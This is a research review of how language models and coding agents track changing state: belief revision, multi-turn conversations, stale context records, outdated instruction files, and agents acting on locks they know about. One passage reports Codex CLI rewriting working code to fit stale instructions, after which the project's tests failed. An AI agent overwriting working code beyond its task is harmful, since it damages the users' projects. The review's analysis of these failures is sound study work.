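Suppose the list includes "the numbers ascend" and "the sum is greater than 10", and the user says that 3, 8, 1 does not satisfy the hidden rule. The sum is 12, so the model should drop the sum rule. If the user later says this was a mistake and the numbers do satisfy the hidden rule, the model should restore the sum rule and drop the ascending rule. To do this, it has to go back to the evidence, because its previous answer no longer contains the sum rule. A second task has the same structure, with faults in an electrical circuit instead of rules and meter readings instead of numbers.

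The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B failed before and after the researchers trained it on the rule task.

| Test | Rules, before | Rules, after | Circuits, before | Circuits, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold: new evidence adds nothing | 47% | 6% | 43% | 20% |
| Revise: the user corrects earlier evidence | 60% | 8% | 63% | 21% |
| Ignore: a remark favours a wrong answer | 84% | 19% | 95% | 35% |

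The failure rates are high partly because the researchers ran each test case several times and counted it as a failure if any run failed. With three runs per case, a model that fails 30% of runs would fail 66% of cases. Still, the improvement on circuits is impressive, since the model had trained only on rules, without distracting remarks.

Simply telling the model to keep track of the valid evidence did not have this effect, and failures to revise in the rule task rose from 60% to 69%. Failures also became more common when more turns separated a mistake from its correction. Two larger models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, also made substantial errors in a pilot study with distracting remarks.

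Remarks attributed to an authority did the most damage. The test defines these as noise, but in ordinary conversation an expert's opinion is often evidence, so a model that takes it into account may be following a sensible habit where it doesn't apply. Failing to revise after an explicit correction is harder to excuse.

*AGM-Bench* found a similar pattern in seven models. They reliably accepted new information, but after several revisions they kept facts that had been withdrawn and dropped others that the new evidence did not affect. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were better at a single revision but declined faster over several.

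### A task spread over several messages

Users rarely say everything at once. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this matters by splitting ordinary test questions into pieces. One question is how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The user then gives the numbers one message at a time, and no message makes an earlier one false.

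Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by 39% on average compared with the original question. When the models got all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting the question lost little information. Scores in the models' best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same question more than doubled.

There are two obvious explanations. A model might lose track of details scattered over several messages, or it might guess the missing details early and stick to its guesses. Laban and colleagues tested further conditions that help to distinguish between these explanations.

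| What the model gets | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per message | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |
| One new piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8% | 65.3% |

Repeating the pieces helped, so some of the loss probably came from scattered details, although the repetition at the end also gave the models another attempt. But in both conditions with repetition, the last message contained everything the model needed, and GPT-4o still did 14 to 26 points worse than in a fresh conversation, so something in the earlier conversation must have made its answers worse.

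Early guesses are a plausible cause. In the coding and mathematics tasks, models scored 30.9% when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4% when they waited until the last fifth. This correlation may not be causal, because some questions may both invite early answers and be harder. Laban and colleagues also found that models gave too little weight to messages in the middle of a conversation, which looks more like losing track of what was said.

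### Removing the model's own replies

A more direct test is to change what the model has said. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took 2,973 finished conversations of the same kind and replaced each of the model's replies except the last with "Acknowledged". They left the user's messages unchanged and had the model write its final reply again. Of the conversation studies covered here, this one comes closest to measuring the effects of a model's own changes.

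The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the effect varied widely between tasks. On tasks where the model had to write commands for other software, the score rose by 0.223. On programming tasks it fell by 0.133, presumably because the earlier replies contained useful code. Among tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, the replacement corrected 51% of the failures and caused 15% of the successes to fail.

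Some failures would also disappear if the model just tried again. To account for this, Li and colleagues took 40 conversations in which Qwen3-14B had done badly and compared removing its earlier replies with having it generate the final reply again from the unchanged conversation. Removing the earlier replies raised the score by 0.36 more, so those replies were part of the problem in these cases.

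They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Most replies made no difference, though, and removing a reply made the result worse in 11% of cases. An agent that deleted everything it had said would therefore lose useful work along with its bad guesses.

This suggests that a model can come to treat its own guess as a fact once the guess is in the conversation. If the model assumes that a function should return a list, and the user never mentions this, the model would later have to check who said what to see that the requirement was its own assumption.

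### Is it a failure of tracking?

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the cause is a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, not a lack of ability. That seems at least partly right. Someone who asks how long Jay will take to get ready might want a rough answer immediately, and the model can't know that four more messages are coming.

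Training results also suggest that models have the ability to keep track of a conversation. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to handle a task split across several messages as they already did when given it all at once. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, without learning from any stronger model.

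Strong models also don't simply forget what came earlier. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests how assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation. Deep into the conversation, GPT-5 still correctly answered 94.0% of the questions it had got right at the start. Several open models lost far more of their initially correct answers.

Newer models have improved only a little on split tasks. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated its tests on recent models and found a drop of 33%, compared with 39% in the original tests. Li and colleagues measured a loss of 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o.

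### When the user changes the request

Adding details is the easy case, because everything the user has said remains true. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) had simulated users change their requests as well as add to them. They describe each request as a task, such as finding a restaurant, and a set of details, such as the city. A user can reveal another detail, change one (Brooklyn instead of New York), or switch to a related task, such as booking a table, that shares some details. Each conversation contained two changes of each kind and ended with a request that matched the original test question.

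GPT 5.5 got 99.0% of the mathematics questions right in their original form and 80.5% at the end of such a conversation. This drop may overstate how badly it tracked the request. Although the nine models differ in ability, they all lost between 16 and 22 points, so some of the conversations may be ambiguous. The comparison also doesn't separate tracking errors from the effect of rewording the questions. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tests models that look up documents. Some systems lost accuracy as soon as a question was rephrased as conversational clues, while others found the right evidence but failed to use it across turns.

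On programming tasks, where the models worked as agents, the results varied more. GPT 5.5 fell from 86% to 80%, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 86% to 84%, and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76%. With only 50 tasks, these differences amount to three tasks at most. Three other models scored zero. At least one of them, GPT 5.1, did so because it kept running out of tool calls, so its score is little evidence of whether it understood the request.

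An agent's early guesses can also leave behind mistaken file edits, as well as a misleading message. If the agent has already edited files to suit an earlier version of the request, it has to understand the correction and then find and undo those edits.

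## Old information that stays after a change

Psychologists have argued since the 1990s about whether outdated facts go on affecting people as they read. Their experiments use changes narrated in stories.

### The former vegetarian

Readers slow down when a story describes a vegetarian called Mary ordering a cheeseburger. It is less obvious whether they should slow down if Mary used to be a vegetarian but has given it up. *Discourse updating* (Richter and Singer, 2017) describes how researchers compared three versions of such a story.

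| Version | What readers know about Mary | Reading time if only the current state matters | Reading time if old facts still matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | She loves junk food | Short | Short |
| Inconsistent | She is a vegetarian | Long | Long |
| Qualified | She used to be a vegetarian | Short | In between |

According to the here-and-now view, readers replace the old fact, so they should be no more surprised when a former vegetarian eats a cheeseburger than when anyone else does. The memory-based view is that the old fact stays in long-term memory, and reading about the cheeseburger brings it back automatically.

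O'Brien, Rizzella, Albrecht and Halleran (1998) found the pattern in the last column. Zwaan and Madden (2004) attributed it to the stories used, and their results with new stories favoured the here-and-now view. O'Brien, Cook and Peracchi replied the same year in *Updating situation models*. In 2010, O'Brien, Cook and Guéraud pointed out that some of the critical words in Zwaan and Madden's stories came at the end of a sentence, where readers pause anyway to make sense of the whole sentence. That pause could hide a small delay. Readers again took longer over the former vegetarian's order in stories that avoided this problem. Another pair of experiments, designed to fix the weaknesses of both sides' stories, favoured the here-and-now view without ruling out the other.

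Whether old information continues to affect readers may depend partly on whether the story explains the change. Kendeou, Smith and O'Brien (2013) had people read that Mary stopped being a vegetarian on her doctor's advice. These people took no longer to read about the cheeseburger than those who had been told she liked junk food. Rapp and Kendeou (2009) found something similar with a character called Albert, whose shoes were buried under magazines and laundry. Readers stopped expecting Albert to be messy if they learned that he had just moved in, but not if they learned only that he was usually neat.

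A reader who slows down at the cheeseburger doesn't necessarily think Mary is still a vegetarian, but old facts can have stronger effects. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow (1988) gave people news reports about a warehouse fire, which mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet. A later report corrected this, saying the closet was empty. People who read the correction named the paint and gas as possible causes just as often as people who hadn't, even though they remembered the correction. Johnson and Seifert (1994) found that people relied on the paint and gas less if they also read that the cause might have been arson.

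### The eagle's wings

Physical objects are closer to what an agent keeps track of. *How are mental simulations updated across sentences?* describes two experiments, each with 84 students, on objects that change shape. In one item, students read "The eagle was moving through the air" and then a sentence in which it rests in its nest that evening. They then saw a picture of an eagle with either spread or folded wings and said whether the text had mentioned the pictured object. The correct answer was yes for either picture, so the position of the wings was irrelevant to the task.

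Students still responded 35 milliseconds faster when the picture showed the eagle's final shape. In a comparison condition, where the shape never changed, the advantage of the matching picture was 26 milliseconds. The researchers had predicted that both shapes would stay active in the students' minds after the eagle landed. That should have made the picture with spread wings easier than it was for students who had never read about the eagle flying, and so reduced the advantage. Instead, the advantage was slightly larger than in the comparison condition, though not reliably so.

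The second experiment added two sentences that continued with the final shape, and the advantage was no longer statistically reliable in that experiment alone. When both experiments were pooled, the advantage was 29 milliseconds with a change and 21 without, and both were reliable. But students had always read about the current shape most recently, so recency could explain the result as well as updating could.

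Sato, Schafer and Bergen also found evidence that readers activate the earlier shape at first. They used Japanese sentences in which the final verb reveals that a cotton kimono is torn. People responded faster to a picture of an intact kimono before the verb and to a picture of a torn one after it. *Sentence-based mental simulations* found no sign that people pictured their first interpretation of a sentence they had initially misread, though the paper acknowledges that later reading might have overwritten the image before the test could detect it.

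The students still remembered the earlier state. In the first experiment, they answered 89% of questions about the first sentence correctly, the same as for the second. A reader can evidently remember that the eagle was flying while mainly picturing it with folded wings.

### What makes a record stale

An agent's context keeps each old observation word for word until the scaffold removes it. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *StateTape*, treat every record in it as a claim about the world that was true when the agent observed it. If a record r entered the context at step τ, and φ(r, s) means that r is true of the world state s, then

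r is stale at step t if φ(r, s(τ)) is true and φ(r, s(t)) is false.

The definition applies whether or not the model still believes the record. It treats each record as a claim about the present, so a record of a function in a file means "the file contains this function", which can become false, rather than "at step 12, the file contained this function", which stays true.

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, call an observation stale if reading the same source again would return something different. This criterion is simpler and easier to check than Yu and colleagues', but the two can disagree. If someone corrects a typo in a comment, an earlier reading of the file becomes stale by Liu and colleagues' criterion, although everything the agent relied on still holds. Conversely, suppose a function called `read_config` calls another function, `load`, and the agent changes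 which file `load` comes from. The text of `read_config` is unchanged, but the function now does something else, so Yu and colleagues count a record of it as stale.

In their main example, an agent has to make a function, `load_config`, check its input. The agent reads `load_config`, which loads a JSON settings file using `read_json`, and then reads `read_json` too. Next, it rewrites `load_config` to load YAML instead, using the function `yaml_io.load`, and to raise an error if a setting is missing.

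After this edit, only the old copy of `load_config` is stale. The copy of `read_json` is still accurate, but nothing calls that function any more, so the agent probably won't need it again. The agent also now needs code it has never read, `yaml_io.load` and `start_server`. The `start_server` function calls `load_config` and has to handle the new error.

### What Claude Code holds before an edit

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark called TraceBench to measure how common such problems are. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Opus 4.8 on 48 tasks that require upgrading a software project from one version to the next. They then examined the agent's context at 403 points across 43 of the tasks, each just before the agent made a group of edits.

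On average, 73.4% of the tokens in the context were unnecessary for the rest of the task. Of these unnecessary tokens, 72.3% (about 53% of the whole context) were in stale records, 10.4% were in records that were still true but that the agent no longer needed, and the rest had never been useful.

The context grew from 5,900 tokens before the first edit to 28,600 after the thirtieth. The unnecessary part grew from 4,400 tokens to 23,000, but its share of the context rose only from 74% to 80%. Most of the context was already unnecessary before the agent had changed anything, so edits can't be the only reason for the unnecessary text.

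The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers counted. GPT-5.4 assigned the labels, aided by fixed rules, and no person has checked them yet. The labels for what the agent needed were based on one reference solution, so code that would help with a different correct solution counted as unnecessary. If the agent read the same function three times and then edited it, all three copies counted as stale. The results also come from a single agent and one set of tasks.

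### Does removing stale records help?

StateTape, Yu and colleagues' system, uses a map of the project's functions and the calls between them. After each edit, it compares the new map with the old one and flags every record that covers a changed function. By default, it either replaces an outdated copy with the current code or deletes the copy and leaves a short note. A small language model can override these defaults, remove other records the agent has finished with, and fetch code the next edit is likely to need.

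StateTape had the highest success rate with all six models and on all three benchmarks. Averaged over the models, its gains over an unmanaged context were 4.9, 2.7 and 3.3 percentage points. The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 5, including a version of StateTape without the small language model.

| Treatment of the context | SWE-EVO | SlopCodeBench | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stays | 41.7% | 9.2% | 63.5% |
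| Hide tool output older than ten turns | 41.7% | 10.2% | 65.0% |
| StateTape, defaults only | 45.8% | 11.2% | 66.2% |
| Full StateTape | 47.9% | 12.8% | 68.4% |

SWE-EVO has 48 tasks, so the defaults solved two more than the unmanaged agent, and the full system solved three more. All 18 comparisons went in the same direction, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation, but the effect is small.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from removing false information, because no condition removes stale records without making other changes. The full system fetches new code, and even the defaults replace the old copy with current code. A shorter context might itself help, though hiding old output helped Sonnet 5 less than the defaults did.

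### Undoing an edit

A stale record can become accurate again if the agent undoes its change. Yu and colleagues state that unless something removes or rebuilds records, the set of stale ones can only grow, which is false by their own definition. Suppose an agent reads that a timeout is 30 seconds, changes it to 60, reads the file again, and then changes it back to 30. The first reading was stale after the first change but is accurate again at the end, and the second reading has become stale. Agents often undo edits, for example when a fix doesn't work or when they remove a line they added for debugging.

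The mistake affects one of the paper's theoretical results. If each of W edits makes at least δ tokens stale, and those tokens stay stale, then the agent processes at least

δ + 2δ + ... + Wδ = δW(W + 1)/2

stale tokens over the whole run. With 30 edits and 100 tokens each, that is 46,500. If the agent reverts some of the edits, the total can be lower.

The claim holds instead for records whose subject has changed at least once since they entered the context, and StateTape flags these records. After a revert, it would usually replace a correct copy with an identical one, which does no harm. It might also prompt the agent to repeat a test whose result was still valid.

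Yu and colleagues also assume that only the agent's edits can make a record false, and that reading files and running tests leave the project unchanged. But a test can write to a database, and other people may be working on the same files. They acknowledge that StateTape can miss even the agent's own edit if it changes a value defined outside any function, although functions all over the project may depend on that value.

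### Stale records and false beliefs

After the agent rewrites `load_config`, its context contains both the old version and the new one it wrote. A model that uses both can know what the function does now. Yu and colleagues describe the buildup of stale records as a growing gap between what the agent believes and what the repository (the project's stored code) contains, but an agent can have an old record in its context without believing it is current.

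How easy this is probably depends on the edit. If the agent rewrites a whole function, the new version is all in one place. This resembles `x = 2` after `x = 4`, which frontier models handle well in StateBench. If the agent makes five small changes to the function, the context may not contain the resulting version, and the model has to work it out by applying the changes to the old copy. Deleting the old copy without a replacement would then do harm. The change to where `load` comes from is harder still, because the edit doesn't mention `read_config`.

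TraceBench does not record whether the agent acted on any of its stale records. With an unmanaged context, Opus 4.8 succeeded on 58.3% of the SWE-EVO tasks, so an agent can complete many tasks even when more than half of its context is stale. A more direct test would remove either a stale record or an equally long record that is true but unnecessary, and compare the agent's next edits. If stale records harm the agent's work only because they are false, removing the stale record should help more.

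### When someone else makes the change

An external change is more likely than the agent's own action to leave the agent with a false belief, because the context may contain no newer information. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an agent working on an online shop reads that orders of 100 or more ship free. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent's knowledge. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answers no.

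Liu and colleagues report error rates from a different setting, with 40 questions that each require facts from several documents. They planted false facts in the documents, let the agent read them, and then immediately restored the original text. An answer was correct if it matched the restored documents. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
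|---|---|---|---|
| The documents never change | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The old text stays in the context | 50% | 62.5% | 40% |
| An alert names the changed file | 35% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| The agent has to view the old and new lines | 10% | 22.5% | 5% |
| The system repairs or removes the old text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second row is weak evidence of how well the models track changes, because they had no sign that a document had changed and little reason to reread something they had opened a step or two earlier. An alert helped mainly when it led the agent to reread the file. In the runs with GLM 5.2, the agent was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread a file after an alert, and in 6 of the 22 where it didn't.

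The fourth row is more relevant to whether old text does harm when the correction is also in the context. Before answering, the agents had to view a comparison that showed the false line and the restored one. They still got 15 of 120 answers wrong, but none when the system had repaired or removed the old text. This resembles the warehouse fire study, where people remembered the correction and used the old fact anyway. However, viewing the changes also made the runs longer and more complicated, so the old text wasn't the only difference between the conditions. The agents also hadn't made these changes themselves, and they might find it easier to set aside text they had deliberately replaced.

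The system repairs observations but does not revise plans or summaries the agent has already based on them, so a summary can still contain an old value after the observation is gone.

### When a fresh query returns old information

Rereading a file gives its current text, but agents also use search tools whose index of a project can be outdated after an edit. Shi (2026), in *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment*, tested what such tools return right after an edit. In one test, the edit renamed a function and updated its caller to match. A tool could then return the caller's new text together with an outdated index entry showing a call to the old name. That combination had never existed in the project, and an agent that trusted it might try to fix a call that wasn't broken.

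Two existing tools, CodeGraph and codebase-memory-mcp, mixed information from different versions of the project at least once in all 30 trials of the renaming test. Shi's tool, which waits until all its information comes from the same version, did not do this in any trial.

The risk depends on how long the mixture lasts. In another of Shi's experiments, an earlier method of combining the information returned one mixture and one invalid answer in 150 trials. Both came less than a millisecond after the edit, and the correct answer was available within 0.8 seconds. A language model usually takes longer than that to write its next query. But codebase-memory-mcp did not refresh automatically in the test, so an agent that never requested a refresh could keep getting the old relations.

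### Instruction files that no longer match the code

Many software projects include a file of instructions for coding agents, and the scaffold puts this file into the context at the start of each session. These files easily go out of date. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which developers had never changed 73.8% of these files after adding them. The notes an agent writes for itself can go out of date in the same way.

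Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the instructions and the existing code disagreed. For example, the instructions might require progress messages to use `print` while all the existing code used a logging system. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each had to add a feature. In 90.1% of the choices between the two conventions, the new code followed the instructions, and in 4.2% it followed the existing code.

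Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the instructions, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how models learn to rank their sources. The model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, and developers train models to prioritize instructions so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. When Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own instructions giving existing code precedence over documentation, the share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%, and the agents stopped rewriting existing code.

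It is debatable whether the agents did anything wrong without that sentence, since they had no evidence that the file was older than the code. A team that had just decided to switch to `print` would have the same files and would want new code to follow the instructions. Claude Code also followed the file less often when the choice affected how the program worked, doing so less than half the time for conventions about money and configuration.

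The outdated instructions also fall outside the definition of a stale record, because they were already false when they entered the context. Reviewing the session's own edits would not reveal the problem, but an earlier session may have caused it. For example, if an agent moves a project from `print` to logging without updating the instruction file, the file will mislead the next agent that works there.

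## Having the state right and acting on it

An agent that uses a file's old path after moving the file may not have worked out the new location, may know it but not act on it, or may be relying on a directory listing from before the move. Telling the agent the new location should help if it hasn't worked it out, but may not help if it already knows.

Mouseli and Moayedi tried to tell these mistakes apart in a small file system whose state keeps changing. They compared a model's answers about the state with its actions, then varied the reasoning the model could see.

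### Locked and unlocked files

The agent has eight turns to move every unlocked log file from `/logs` to `/archive`, leave locked files alone, and make sure that a separate file, `report.txt`, is locked at the end. There are three log files, and the opening message gives the lock status of all four files. Once the agent has issued two commands, and again after four and after six, a background job picks a file at random and toggles it, which means that it locks an unlocked file or unlocks a locked one. The agent learns which file the job toggled, but not whether it is now locked. These changes are external, but the announcements give the agent enough information to work out whether each file is locked without checking.

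The table shows an episode in which Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, acts without reasoning. At the start, `alpha.log` is unlocked and the other three files are locked. The command `stat` looks up whether a file is locked. The last two columns show which files are locked after each reply, worked out by hand from the opening message and the announcements.

| Command | Reply | `beta.log` | `gamma.log` |
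|---|---|---|---|
| `cd /logs` | Now in `/logs` | locked | locked |
| `ls` | `beta.log`, `gamma.log`; job toggles `gamma.log` | locked | unlocked |
| `stat gamma.log` | Unlocked | locked | unlocked |
| `mv gamma.log` | Moved; job toggles `beta.log` | unlocked | unlocked |
| `stat beta.log` | Unlocked | unlocked | unlocked |
| `mv beta.log` | Moved; job toggles `beta.log` | locked | unlocked |
| `stat beta.log` | Locked | locked | unlocked |
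| `done` | | locked | unlocked |

The agent's success is no evidence that it tracked anything, because it looked up the lock after every toggle. All three lookups were unnecessary, and the last was for a file it had already archived. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B looked up locks about three times per episode, nearly twice as often as with reasoning, but it still broke the rule far more often.

Mouseli and Moayedi calculated the share of the agent's attempts to move or delete a file in `/logs` that were aimed at locked files. They also varied how much of the agent's earlier writing stayed in the context, but always kept its commands and the tools' replies.

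| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Reasoning at each step, none of it kept | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Reasoning at each step, short reply notes kept | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Reasoning at each step, all of it kept | 1.4% | 3.4% |

The reasoning agents didn't achieve this by avoiding the task, since Qwen3-8B completed about 75% of episodes with reasoning and 44% without. Almost all the benefit came from reasoning afresh before each command, which gives a model extra steps of computation, as it does with the three cups. Keeping the earlier reasoning added little in these short episodes, but in episodes of sixteen turns it lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

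### Notes that go out of date

Stored notes did help agents that couldn't reason before acting. On 400 saved decisions, keeping the earlier reasoning lowered Qwen3.5-9B's violations from 39 to 5. But the agent also made fewer safe moves of log files, 24 compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh without notes.

Notes can mislead an agent when something changes after it writes them. For each model, Mouseli and Moayedi collected 75 cases in which the agent had correctly noted that a log file was unlocked and a background job then locked it. Without reasoning or notes, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 10 cases. With its notes in the context, it did so in 31. When the researchers left the file unlocked, so that the note was still correct, it moved the file in 36 cases, so the announcement that the file had been locked had hardly any effect on it. The harm from notes may be specific to this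 model, since Qwen3.5-9B made 20 unsafe moves without notes and 17 with them.

When Qwen3.5-9B was allowed to reason in addition to reading its notes, it made one unsafe move and often checked whether the file was locked instead. Qwen3-8B still made 21 unsafe moves. In all 21 cases, the job had toggled the same file earlier in the episode, and the written reasoning wrongly concluded that the file was unlocked, so these were failures to work out the state. The model seems to have had trouble telling the two announcements apart. In a rerun, labelling each announcement with the command it followed cut the unsafe moves from 26 to 13.

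### Right answers and wrong commands

Mouseli and Moayedi interrupted the task to ask whether a given file was currently locked, then compared the probabilities the model gave to "locked" and "unlocked". When the file had not been toggled since its value was last shown, Qwen3-8B's answers scored an AUROC of 0.99 without reasoning. When a toggle had made that value outdated, they scored 0.28. A model that had lost track would score about 0.5, so 0.28 means that it tended to give the old value. Reasoning raised this score to 0.77.

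In most of the violations, the agent tried to move a file that its context correctly showed as locked, so reliance on old values does not explain them. Qwen3-8B without reasoning committed 112 violations on log files. In 106 of them, the last value shown for the file was "locked" and no toggle had followed. That value could come from the opening message, a lookup or the agent's own command. Many of these locks had changed earlier in the episode, but the last value shown was current.

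The figure is partly due to the agent looking up locks so often that it seldom tried to move a file whose last shown value was outdated. The readouts came from a different set of saved prompts, so we can't be sure that the model would have answered correctly in those 106 cases. But it answered almost perfectly in cases of this kind, so ignorance of the state is an unlikely explanation.

If an agent already knows that a file is locked, telling it again should help little. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this on 400 saved prompts per model by inserting different texts just before the command. One of these texts was an accurate table of every file's lock status and location.

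| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B, violations per attempt | Qwen3.5-9B, violations per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| A row of dots as long as the model's reasoning | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| An accurate table of the state | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

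The table lowered the violation rate per attempt, but Qwen3-8B committed more violations in total because it made fewer lookups (down from 155 to 18) and more move commands (up from 79 to 148). The dots had no effect, so extra text alone doesn't explain why reasoning helps. Mouseli and Moayedi suggest that reasoning works out the current locks, as the table does, but also connects them to what the task allows.

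### Swapping the reasoning

If reasoning connects the state to the command, changing the reasoning should change the command even when the history stays the same. The researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in any of 114 pairs. When given the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, almost as many as the 45 in which it moved the file when it was unlocked. Qwen3.5-9B behaved the same way.

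The researchers then made 122 pairs in which the background job toggled the file once, so that the opening message gave the wrong value.

| Reasoning given to Qwen3-8B | Moves the file when it is now locked | Moves the file when it is now unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 |
| Its own | 4 | 37 |
| Written for the other version | 39 | 4 |

Without reasoning, the model got this backwards, as it would if its command depended on the opening message. This is the clearest example in these experiments of an agent using an old value. The model's own reasoning corrected the mistake, and the swapped reasoning brought it back. The evidence from Qwen3.5-9B is less convincing. On 303 such pairs, reasoning cut its moves of locked files from 98 to 7, but its moves of unlocked files barely changed (from 13 to 12), so it may only have become more cautious.

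A swap replaces all of the reasoning, including any plan. When the researchers instead changed only the explicit statements about the lock, writing "unlocked" for "locked", the decision to move the file changed in just one pair. In one edited text, `alpha.log` was described as unlocked, but the conclusion was still not to touch it, and the agent left it alone. The command seems to depend more on the conclusion about what to do than on the stated fact behind it. The researchers made these edits after the model had finished its plan, so the fact may still have mattered while the model was forming the plan.

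### Where the answer and the command come from

The readout and the command could disagree because the model computes them from different parts of the prompt. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this with activation patching. They took two histories that differed in one lock and ended each either with the question about that lock or with the marker after which the model types a command. They then copied activations from the locked version into the unlocked one, at one layer and one group of positions at a time, and calculated

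R = (x_patched − x_unlocked) / (x_locked − x_unlocked).

For the question, x is the model's preference for "locked" over "unlocked". For the command, x is the log-probability of moving the file. An R of 1 means the copied activations account for the whole difference between the two versions, and an R of 0 means they account for none of it.

In Qwen3-8B, copying the activations from the part of the history after the lock's value appeared gave an R of up to 0.57 for the command, but at most 0.19 for the answer. The answer depended mostly on the activations at the words of the question, where R reached 0.72. The same difference appeared in toggled pairs where both the answer and the command followed the old value.

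This fits the idea that models assemble an answer late, when it is needed, so a state readout may not show the state that the next command uses. The experiment doesn't prove that the model holds two separate versions of the state, and the two outputs also differ in form, since one is a single word and the other is a command of several tokens.

A model can also act safely when its answers about the state are poor. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 on questions about outdated locks both with and without reasoning, but reasoning made its commands much safer.

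### Locks the agent changes itself

Both main models are small and come from one developer. In further tests on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, reasoning lowered the violation rate at every size. The reduction was 20.5 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model but 11.5 for the largest, so it could be smaller still for the larger models used in today's agents.

The toggles were also external, though the agent can lock and unlock files itself. Those commands would be a good test of whether it tracks its own changes, because the only receipt is "ok". Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B locked a log file about 0.4 times per episode, or roughly 200 times in 500 episodes. With reasoning, it almost never did. But the paper's appendix only counts these commands and doesn't report how often the agent later tried to move a file it had locked. Some of the 106 violations may be such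 attempts, because the analysis treats the agent's own lock command as one way a value can appear. The researchers can replay every episode, so the number should be easy to find.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a task where its own moves changed the state. The model had to fetch a key and pass through a locked door on a small grid. At each step it received a fresh map and no history, so it had nothing to remember and no old values to confuse it. In three cases the researchers describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and then tried to go that way anyway.

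Here too, the model's reasoning influenced which action it chose. When Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt for one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, the model gave 60% to 67% of the probability to the action from the other decision and 13% to 17% to the action it had originally taken. Pushing the activations toward a particular action succeeded in 3.6% of cases, no more often than pushing them in a random direction. Replacing the activations of twelve consecutive tokens succeeded in 20.8%.

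### Stating a fact or stating what to do

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, on changes it had made itself. A user asks the agent to carry out the steps of a purchasing project, often out of order. The agent has to do each step only once, unless the user orders it to repeat one, so it has to know which steps it has already done. A step is done when the agent has executed it and has a receipt.

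In one episode, the agent obtained an insurance certificate at turn 15. At turn 20, the user mentioned the certificate again and gave a new work order number, but didn't ask the agent to redo the step. An accurate checklist in the prompt showed the step as done. The agent acknowledged this and then repeated the step.

The table gives the share of episodes that met the researchers' strict standard of success when the model did not reason at each turn.

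| What the agent gets | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| The transcript | 38% |
| The transcript and an accurate checklist | 55% |
| A line about the requested step, such as "already done" or "execute now" | 84% |
| The same line, and a program that blocks forbidden steps | 98% |

We can learn little about the agent from the last row, because with perfect information about the steps, the blocking program would produce a perfect score even for an agent that tried to do everything the user mentioned. The difference between the second and third rows is more informative. The agent has the state in both, but the line also identifies the relevant step and often includes what to do about it. The experiment doesn't show which of these two additions helps more. When the agent reasoned at each turn, the differences between the conditions shrank.

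A list of finished steps that the agent wrote itself also worked better than the accurate checklist, although nobody checked the agent's list for errors. Similarly, in the lock task, the model did better with its own reasoning than with an accurate table. Perhaps writing down a step's status makes the model work out what that status means for the current request.

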